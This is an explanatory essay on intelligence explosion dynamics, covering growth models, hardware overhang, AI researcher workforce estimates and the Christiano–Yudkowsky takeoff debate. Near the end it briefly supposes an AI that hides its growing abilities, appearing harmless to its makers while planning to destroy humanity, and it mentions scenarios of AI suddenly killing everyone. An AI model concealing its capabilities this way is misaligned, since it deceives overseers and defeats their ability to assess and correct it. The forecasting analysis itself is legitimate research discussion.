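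In the chip series, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p is 2. Bostrom's I² also gives a p of 2, and Solomonoff's model approaches the same exponent as machines come to dominate the community. Moravec (1999) explains why in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumes that every equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. A constant number of human researchers adds knowledge at a constant rate, so speed grows exponentially and p is 1. If computers do the research, they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. This multiplies the right-hand side of the growth law by another factor of A, which raises p from 1 to 2.

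These curves rise fast but contain no jumps. A has a definite value and slope at every moment before the blow-up date, so its gain over a short enough interval is as small as we like. In the version with separate chip generations, speed rises in steps, but each step is a doubling, equal to two years of progress at the old rate and far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Yet eight doublings occur in the fourth year before its last day, equal to sixteen years of progress at the old rate.

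If chips double in speed every two years under human researchers, the smooth law with a p of 2 reaches infinite speed after about 2.9 years, while the series of separate generations takes four. The smooth law gets there sooner because, under it, designers benefit from every tiny improvement immediately instead of waiting for the next chip.

### Why the length of a generation matters

If A grows at the rate kA^p, any p above 1, even 1.001, gives a blow-up date. Ord shows that infinite growth looks easy to achieve partly because of this choice of formula. He replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the sum of dA/f(A) over all levels of A. There is a blow-up date only if this sum is finite.

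For f(A) = A log A, the sum is infinite. The percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from each other. Ord regards the middle ground between exponential growth and reaching infinity in a finite time as narrow, as long as growth is smooth, since f(A) = A(log A)^1.01 is enough to make A reach infinity in a finite time.

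The middle ground becomes much wider when AI improves in separate generations. Suppose every generation takes the same time and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion. The sequence never reaches infinity, because by any given date only finitely many generations have passed and each has added a finite amount. The smooth equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same value, would reach infinity after a single generation time.

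Ord proves that a blow-up requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no blow-up, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, a gain of just 1/n per generation is enough. The generation times in the second case add up to about a hundred years, so the first case would be far more dramatic to live through, even though it never blows up.

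The chip series meets both conditions, because its generation times add up to four years and its speed doubles without end. Moravec found that speed does not have to double with each generation. According to Ord, it is enough for the nth generation of chips to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is too slow.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero in practice. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips could take decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. A program can rewrite the instructions and tools around an AI model in seconds, but these are such a small part of AI development that the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

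If no cycle in the chip series can be shorter than three months, speed never becomes infinite, but most of the acceleration remains. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it grows sixteenfold a year instead of about 1.4-fold under human designers. It reaches a thousand times its starting level after 5.25 years, compared with twenty years at the human rate.

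Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI as a whole. Ability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once generation times cannot fall further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off.

The last phase could begin for many reasons. There may be limits to what any mind can work out, to what the available energy and matter can support, or to what silicon chips and neural networks can do. Training data may lack information about some fields, and the AI that starts the process may have flaws that its successors can't overcome. An explosion might therefore stop well short of the highest possible intelligence.

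### What measurements can settle

Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an AI company is heading for a blow-up. The blow-up conditions concern the whole future course of growth, and slow progress at one stage can give way to faster progress later, or the reverse.

A measure of AI ability can grow at an ever-higher percentage rate without becoming infinite at a finite date, so a rising growth rate doesn't establish that p is above 1 in the law kA^p. Suppose the measure, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. It would still pass a thousand times its starting level within a year.

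Available measures of AI ability are so rough that it could be very hard to tell whether p is slightly above or slightly below the threshold of 1. As A rises tenfold, the percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth if p is 0.9 and rises by about a quarter if p is 1.1. Ord still counts an estimate of p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests tracking how the estimate changes and how far generation times can fall, and thinks governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

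### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could grow quickly enough for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that anyone who predicts such growth should provide strong evidence for it.

By that standard, Thorstad finds Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis too weak. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design computers. Like Ord, Thorstad thinks a local observation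 can't establish how growth will continue. For the same reason, sceptics can infer only so much from a slowdown, though Thorstad would reply that they don't bear the burden of proof.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chips have continued to improve, but the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom's assumption that design effort was constant is therefore wrong. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone to make.

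The eighteenfold rise weakens the feedback argument only modestly, however. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about three-millionfold over the same period. Eighteen is roughly three million to the power of 0.2, so the growing difficulty lowers the exponent p by about 0.2. If research effort grew in proportion to chip capacity, p would be about 1.8 instead of 2. This rough estimate comes from one industry and assumes that extra thinking can substitute for everything else chip research needs. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while p stays well above 1.

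Thorstad also objects that research effort might grow far more slowly than chip capacity. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. If the designers' output rose only with the logarithm of chip capacity, the chip example would follow the A log A formula. Growth would still overtake every exponential but would have no blow-up date. If ideas also became harder to find at the rate estimated above, growth would eventually be slower than exponential.

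Part of the answer is that the scales are partly conventional, since chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A more direct reply is that faster chips can run the same designer faster. A designer running a thousand times as fast would be no cleverer, but it could do a thousand times as much thinking in a day. The performance figures don't measure this speedup, because they describe how much answers improve with more computation. However, the extra speed only helps if the designer doesn't spend most of the day waiting for an experiment or a factory.

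Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks concerns this kind of waiting. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he doubts that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Heat also limits how much energy engineers can push through a circuit, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

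These objections are strong against the chip series, which leaves no time to build a factory that takes years, but weaker against a process that improves only the software on existing chips. Physical limits determine where growth must end, but we can infer little from them about how fast it could be before then. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite growth, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

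Thorstad illustrates a bottleneck with an algorithm in which nine tenths of the processes can be sped up and the rest can't. However fast the nine tenths become, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast as before. If AI research works the same way, this is a good argument against infinite growth and perhaps against machines that are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

Ord, however, points out that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. It would fit three years of progress at the human rate into less than four months, which meets the "years into months" definition of an intelligence explosion. The share of the work that stays slow therefore matters a great deal. If it is half instead of a tenth, automation can at most double the speed of progress.

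## Spare computing power and the last missing component

The fast nine tenths of Thorstad's algorithm can keep improving while the slow tenth limits the whole algorithm. When a technology lacks one component, the rest can improve for decades with little visible effect, and all of that improvement takes effect at once when the missing component arrives.

Computing power could build up before the software for powerful AI exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines its title as a situation where there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software. People could switch that hardware to AI, and there would soon be many of these systems. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for some time.

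Suppose the computing power that a large project can afford doubles every two years and eventually becomes just enough to run one AI system with human ability. If the software is ready by then, the project starts with one copy and needs twenty years to reach a thousand. If the software takes another twenty years to write, the project starts with a thousand copies, even though hardware has improved at the same steady rate.

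AI Impacts' measure of a jump doesn't apply to the number of copies, because that number starts from zero. Whether a broader measure jumps depends on what the hardware that runs the copies was doing before the software arrived.

### Early software and late software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument they attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff and others. On this argument, computers with more processing power than a human brain will be cheap within a few decades. Somebody will then probably write software with broadly human abilities within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

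Sandberg summarised their case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Critics of the hardware argument usually dispute its second step, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to build a mind. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that AI research has to be done in sequence. Important insights are rare, researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

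If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left to run more copies, so at first an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as the hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have passed human equivalence long before the software is ready. The developers can then immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Salamon (2011) likewise points out that a program thinks faster on a faster computer, while brains run at a fixed rate.

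Software optimists should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth explosion.

That conclusion assumes that hardware keeps improving throughout the delay and that the software arrives more or less complete. If the software instead arrives in stages that are each useful, each stage will take up some of the hardware, and even a late explosion could be smooth.

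The argument also has an internal tension, because if extra people can't speed up AI research much, it is unclear why thousands of extra automated researchers would. Trammell (2026) explains the economics in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Twice as many factories can always make twice the goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and making it a second time is mostly worthless. If research is sequential, one AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would help far more than a thousand copies at normal speed, at least where experiments don't limit the pace.

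### Copying a brain

Brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which a computer simulates a particular brain closely enough to think as that brain did. It requires scanners that can record the brain's structure, a good model of how its cells behave, and computers that can run the simulation. All three could improve a little every year without producing anything useful, because a simulation with a tenth of its connections wrong might produce only noise. Once the simulation was accurate, it could do any desk job.

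In *Discontinuous paths*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts considers emulation an unusually plausible route to an abrupt jump because engineers would be "stealing" a technology instead of designing it. She imagines an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Human lock-picking tools get slightly better each year, but this doesn't advance human nanotechnology until a lock opens. Inventors usually build worse versions of a device first and learn from them how to make a good one. People who copy a finished design can skip this step because they only have to copy it accurately enough for it to work.

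Real neuroscientists would learn how parts of the brain work, and engineers could use those lessons in ordinary AI well before anyone emulated a whole human brain. Emulations of small animals would presumably come first too. A working mouse emulation would be a clear warning, although going from mouse to human might then need little more than extra scanning and computing power.

The order in which the components arrive matters for emulation too. If computing power comes last, the first emulation will need an enormous computer, and emulations will multiply only as chips get cheaper. If the model of the cells comes last, existing computers may be able to run thousands of emulations straight away. Sandberg suggested speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation would arrive early, while hardware was still the limit. He warned that if neuroscience stalled, emulation would carry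 the same risk as AI software that arrives late.

Grace found it strange that people expect a jump from ordinary AI as well as from brain emulation, but for entirely different reasons. A missing component could cause a jump in both cases. However, AI developers have no finished design to copy, so the comparison works only if an almost complete AI researcher is nearly worthless, as an almost complete emulation might be.

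### How many AI researchers could today's chips run?

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce could appear if expert-level AI researchers existed now. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and Chan and colleagues put the number that OpenAI alone could generate at about 10^13 a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a human researcher. This gives

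10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers,

or 20 million. The number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million in October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate depends heavily on how one measures a day's work.

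| Measure of a worker | What one worker needs | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Processing power of a human brain (Epoch AI) | 10^15 operations a second | about 100,000 |

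The last row is closest to the reasoning of 2010, which compared computers with brains. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total, so even 100,000 is about ten times that number.

Neither estimate means that these workers exist. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models. Such a system might cost far more because it is larger or has to write much more text to solve a hard problem. If it cost 100 times as much, the number of researchers would fall from 20 million to 200,000. The cost would have to rise 4,000-fold to reduce the number to 5,000, or 400-fold at the low end of the range.

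Long projects are another reason for caution. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia's newest chips could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second in response to requests 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million for requests 128,000 tokens long. A research assistant that has to keep months of work in view could therefore be much more expensive than one that answers short questions. The size of the workforce depends directly on the number of tokens per unit of useful work, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured.

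High running costs might not last, though. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a system that cost 100 times too much would become affordable in between eight months and two years. The workforce would then grow very quickly rather than appear all at once.

### Are there any chips to spare?

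The AI industry has nothing like the decades of unused hardware that Shulman and Sandberg imagined. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a company's customers, its research on stronger models and its safety research all compete for the same chips.

Supply is also growing more slowly than demand. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run models of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use seems to grow about tenfold. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips alone could still have handled all the tokens processed worldwide with a large open model, if requests were not too long. If both trends continue, the ratio of capacity to demand will fall to about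 a third of its previous value each year. Epoch AI stresses that its estimates are highly uncertain.

But hardware already in use also counts as a reserve if its owner can divert it. On the central estimate, a company with an expert-level AI researcher could run 2 million of them on a tenth of the chips that serve its customers. The company would lose some revenue, and the new researchers would need more chips for their experiments.

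Some of this capacity comes from the way companies develop AI. AI Impacts distinguishes between searching for a good design, training a system and running it, and supposes that each takes much less computing power than the one before. A company that has just trained a system therefore has enough hardware to run many copies of it. A contributor to *Taboo "compute overhang"* lists this difference between building and running among several things that people confuse by calling them all "overhang". Unlike the reserve of 2010, this spare capacity reappears with every new model, even when the industry is short of chips.

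AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a jump, because here too the new system only replaces a slightly worse one. But it says it may have overlooked a stronger form of the argument.

### Do partial versions use up the reserve?

Today's AI systems can't replace a researcher, but they earn money, and companies buy chips to run them, so a reserve of spare computing power can hardly build up for decades. AI Impacts also argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached human-level AI.

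If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* explains why some people think racing ahead is safer. They argue that if humanity always uses a large share of its computing power to run its smartest AIs, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of extremely fast minds, and society has time to adapt. The article calls this "a pretty bad argument", partly because intelligence probably has thresholds. Its example is chimpanzees and humans, whose abilities differ enormously even though the transition between them was gradual.

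If there is such a threshold in AI research, keeping the chips busy offers little protection against a sudden intelligence explosion. The same chips could run a useful assistant one week and an independent researcher the next. Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether slightly worse versions of that researcher would remove the surprise.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls threshold effects the most compelling argument for a jump, though it considers none of the specific proposals likely. It gives a small example from language models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improves its answers only once the model is large enough, so the technique looks useless in smaller models. But performance with the technique improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the point where it overtakes performance with the ordinary method.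 Anyone who had measured both from the start could have predicted the crossover. Developers could look for a missing component in the same way, by testing methods that don't yet improve results.

### Pauses and physical limits

A reserve could also build up if AI companies stopped improving their models while chip factories kept running. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that computing power grows whatever a laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses has more computing power at each later level of ability than it would have had without the pause. If computing power grew 3.4-fold a year, a two-year pause would leave the laboratory with almost twelve times as much. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips would avoid much of this effect.

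There is little historical evidence that pauses lead to jumps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concludes that overhang is uncommon and finds only a partial case, in land speed records, where it did not last. A commenter proposes the US Navy as another example. It built few ships under the treaty limits of the interwar years while aircraft kept improving, then built aircraft carriers rapidly during the Second World War. The author replies that the figures are unreliable and that the size of a navy mostly depends on the international situation. Most countries build more warships when they are at war, whether or not they paused before.

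A larger reserve also lets a surge go further before it needs more hardware. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the abilities that software makes possible and those that the available chips, power and cooling can support. Suppose an AI company needs 100 times as much computing power for a far more capable system as for its first human-level one. If its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, it will wait almost four years without a reserve, and just under two with a tenfold reserve. At the paper's much slower illustrative growth rate, a continuous 0.25 a year, the waits are about 18 and 9 years. Better algorithms would shorten these waits by reducing the computing power the new system needs.

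## Christiano's forecast of gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky's reply

A missing component can leave a large reserve of computing power untapped only if AI systems without it are far less useful than systems with it. Paul Christiano thinks such large differences in usefulness are rare. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that AI would transform the world in stages, each obvious at the time and faster than the last. Yudkowsky thinks the world may look fairly ordinary until very shortly before AI overwhelms it. Both expect AI to speed up its own development enormously, so they mostly disagree about the years before that happens.

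The two positions go back to Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people built on each other's inventions over decades. Yudkowsky expected the AI revolution to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be emulated brains, which seems less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation. Christiano also expects a gradual takeoff, but his forecast doesn't depend on emulation.

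### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano observes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. He argues that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world, because it would add almost as much to economic growth and military power as the better one would.

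For example, Christiano expects AI that can make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive years before AI that can make it grow by 100%. He disagrees with the view that growth will accelerate from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth at around 30%.

The argument fails if a single discovery separates a useless AI from an extremely powerful one, because then no slightly worse version comes first. It also fails if the slightly worse version comes first but changes very little, like a nuclear pile with a k of 0.99. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule. He says he would be fairly convinced of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for a jump with nuclear weapons.

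Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in writing on 14 and 15 September 2021, in one of a series of conversations that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded) later published. Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers at a moderate pace. In his example, people working alone would double the quality of AI every year, and AI systems contribute a little at first and then more and more. Once they contribute as much as the people do, the two together double the quality of AI in about six months. AI therefore can't already be doubling its own abilities every ten seconds when it catches up with people, unless its contribution somehow skips all the speeds in between.

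Christiano expected rapid acceleration once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If this halving continued, the field would be moving a thousand times as fast as at the start within a year of the first doubling. So his gradual takeoff can easily include an intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of advances made in months.

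### The doubling test

Christiano also proposed a test to distinguish the two kinds of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, it doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. World output currently takes about 25 years to double.

| Time in which world output doubles | Growth per year |
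|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even the stage that makes the takeoff "slow" would therefore involve growth almost seven times as fast as today's. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who took part in the same series of conversations, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than anyone with a mainstream view expects. He thinks it is more useful to compare both men's scenarios with mainstream expectations than with each other.

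The test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose world output A grows according to dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction, 2^(1−p), of the time the previous one took. If that fraction is a quarter, a four-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling, and the economy just passes. It fails if the fraction is any smaller, so growth passes the test whenever p is 3 or less.

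In the chip series, p was 2. An economy with the same exponent would double in four years, then two, then one, then six months, and so on, which easily meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Its output would also become infinite four years after the four-year doubling ended, so a takeoff can be slow by his definition and still be singular. The definition excludes a leap, or growth that accelerates even faster than in the chip series.

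AI Impacts has generalised the test to any doubling time, n, to look for precedents in estimates of past world output. The general test is whether an economy always completed a doubling in 4n years or less before it doubled in n years. The limit of 3 on the growth exponent is the same for every n.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. After the 2021 debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance to the slow takeoff he expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, that was about four percentage points lower than before the debate.

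### Competition, money and secrets

Christiano's forecast depends on how much money the AI industry will be spending at the time of takeoff. In 2021 he thought the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he expected these sums to reach trillions. He reasoned that with so much investment, developers would already have made any large improvement that was cheap to make. He would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost, though he would accept a tenfold return in a case chosen for its success.

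The same reasoning applies to an AI that could take over the world. If a company can raise enough money to train one, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI. That weaker AI would have earned enormous profits, so Christiano thinks somebody would have built it.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players in the 2010s and broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano replies that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records. He thinks that even AlphaGo's jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects fewer such cases as investment grows, but concedes that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

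Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI system might work only after its developers learn one particular trick, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range during training. Christiano agrees that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he doesn't expect it to happen to the best systems in the field, because their developers have already used the tricks that bring easy gains.

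Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's forecast describes an unusually efficient industry. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", discoverable facts that few people have found. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while almost all the money for better ways of travelling went elsewhere. Plenty of companies were spending billions on software before AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with comparable computers was trying to build a strong Go player. He argues that a trillion dollars of AI research would not produce the intermediate steps if hardly any of it went to the approach that turned out to matter.

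Chip manufacturing is closer to what Christiano has in mind, with a few rich competitors and a long series of small improvements. Yudkowsky allows that AI could end up in this state, but asks how anyone could be confident of it in advance. Since 2021 the AI industry has moved some way towards Christiano's picture, because several large companies now develop very similar systems and employ thousands of researchers. This makes a cheap and neglected route to much better AI less likely, but companies that follow the same approach could all overlook the same alternative.

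Christiano describes one way his forecast could fail. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. The intermediate systems would then have been useless because of policy rather than technology, and the chips might have been improving steadily the whole time.

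### A smooth line on which graph?

Yudkowsky grants that some continuity will always be visible in hindsight, because people will be able to find earlier AI systems that pointed towards the final one. He doubts that this tells anyone much beforehand, since a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and still have little effect. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, was a clear forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but in his view only the second version was good enough to start replacing other methods. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

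Christiano answers that whatever the final system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, though he makes no strong claim about how much of the technology they contained. If an AI can set off a runaway process that lasts a day, he argues, then years earlier another AI could have set off one lasting a month, and the slower explosion would have happened first.

The first nuclear reactor supports this reply fairly well, since it was barely above the threshold and its power rose slowly. The size of the steps in k matters more here than whether a threshold exists. If developers raise an AI's k in small steps, the first AI that can keep improving without people will improve slowly. But if one new model takes k from well below 1 to far above it, no slow version will come first.

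People disagreed in the same way about language models. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could tell from the trend when particular abilities would appear. Researchers at OpenAI may have believed that larger models would be better, but they couldn't have said in 2015 how large a model had to be to become interesting.

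Yudkowsky accused gradualists of a shell game, in which they point to a smoothly rising score and then promise that the abilities people care about will improve smoothly too. Christiano offered to forecast any measure that Yudkowsky thought important, including revenue, jobs and benchmark results, and was sceptical of a view whose defenders couldn't name one. His demand is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A smooth trend helps predict an intelligence explosion only if researchers know which point on it corresponds to an AI that can do their work, and Barnett's graph doesn't mark that point.

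### Could output figures miss the approach?

Yudkowsky thinks world output is an especially poor guide. He expects it to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that modern economies reject most small improvements. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would achieve little when companies wait years for permission to sell it. An AI that can build houses cheaply doesn't help where the law prevents people from building them. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car.

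Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth. Some countries may refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that the whole world would. His answer is plausible for the long run, but less reassuring if the period between useful AI and extremely powerful AI lasts only a year or two, since planning and building a factory can take longer.

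An AI system might also conceal its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. Its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year, so its makers see disappointing progress even though its intelligence quadruples.

AI could fail the doubling test even without regulation or deception, however. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* separates the AI-driven part of the economy from the rest. If the AI part starts small, it can grow very rapidly for years with little effect on the total, and it may be close to transforming everything by the time it makes a visible difference.

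For example, suppose AI produces 1% as much as the rest of the economy, which grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling of total output ends after 4.1 years and the first one-year doubling begins after 4.3 years, so the economy narrowly passes the test. If AI's output quadruples every year, the first four-year doubling ends after 3.2 years, but the first one-year doubling begins after 2.9 years, so the economy fails the test even though AI's output grows at a constant percentage rate.

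A failed test would therefore be weak evidence that AI ability had jumped. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead asks how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

### Mediocre self-improvement

In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones. They could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect their next generation of computer chips to take the usual year and a half. Past trends in technology reflect how much thinking people put in, and they may not last once machines do the thinking.

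Christiano can accept all of this. He too expects AI that improves AI to cause runaway growth. But he argues that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it, and before that it will help only slightly. Each stage speeds up progress, with no sudden jump in the rate.

Yudkowsky replied with his comparison to the nuclear pile, in which a tiny increase in k completely changes the outcome. He also argued that "before" need not mean years before. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre improvements in their own thinking to building the first crude AI systems, which is almost no time by evolutionary standards. Mediocre self-improving AI might likewise come only a month before great self-improving AI.

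The Astral Codex Ten post questions the comparison with neutrons because an AI doesn't lose its improvements the way a pile loses neutrons. Any AI that can consistently improve itself is therefore "critical" in some sense. But k can still fall below 1 as the easy improvements run out.

A better objection in the same post is that the human work needed for each breakthrough may shrink gradually as AI improves. It would then fall to very small amounts, such as 0.001 hours, before reaching zero, and removing the last few seconds would make hardly any difference. A leap would require AI to be almost useless for research until it could do all of it. The post argues that this is unlikely, because interns already do much of the work in some laboratories while a brilliant professor solves the few problems they can't. This is a good reason to expect intermediate stages, but the problems that only the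 professor can solve could still limit the pace.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a geologically short time humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world, though their brains changed much less dramatically. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. If AI models grow by similar steps, most steps may bring ordinary improvements and one may bring far more.

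Some people also draw a conclusion about timing from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about one year. Astral Codex Ten, which makes this calculation, calls the comparison very forced, and there is no reason to expect AI research to match the pace of natural selection.

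The number of neurons may also understate the biological change. Philipp Khaitovich and colleagues compared energy use in five tissues of humans, chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys and mice. According to Physics Today's *Have humans traded brawn for brains?* (2014), they found that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, appears to have evolved much faster in humans than in the other species. Their study concerned metabolism, so it can't show how much the change contributed to intelligence, but it is a reason not to treat a human brain as simply a larger chimpanzee brain.

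Much of the rise in human power came after our species evolved. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, while writing is only about 5,000 years old and nuclear reactors less than a century old. People learn from each other, so each generation can start with what earlier generations discovered. *Homo erectus*, an earlier species, probably had language but no mathematics. It spread across most of the Old World but never became as dominant as modern humans. Yudkowsky agrees that people needed cultural inventions as well as brains to build a nuclear plant, and that these inventions came extremely fast compared with genetic change.

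Cultural learning could turn small changes in the brain into a large change in power. If a group forgets discoveries as fast as it makes them, its knowledge stays roughly constant. A slight improvement in memory, teaching or language could let it make discoveries faster than it forgets them, and knowledge would then accumulate for thousands of generations. This is another case where crossing a threshold starts a feedback loop. But today's language models already learn from an enormous record of human culture, so AI doesn't have to wait for that accumulation to begin.

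### Was evolution trying to build a scientist?

Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on the abilities that let humans do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may have been possible for a long time without evolving. Once such changes helped individuals survive and reproduce, they evolved quickly.

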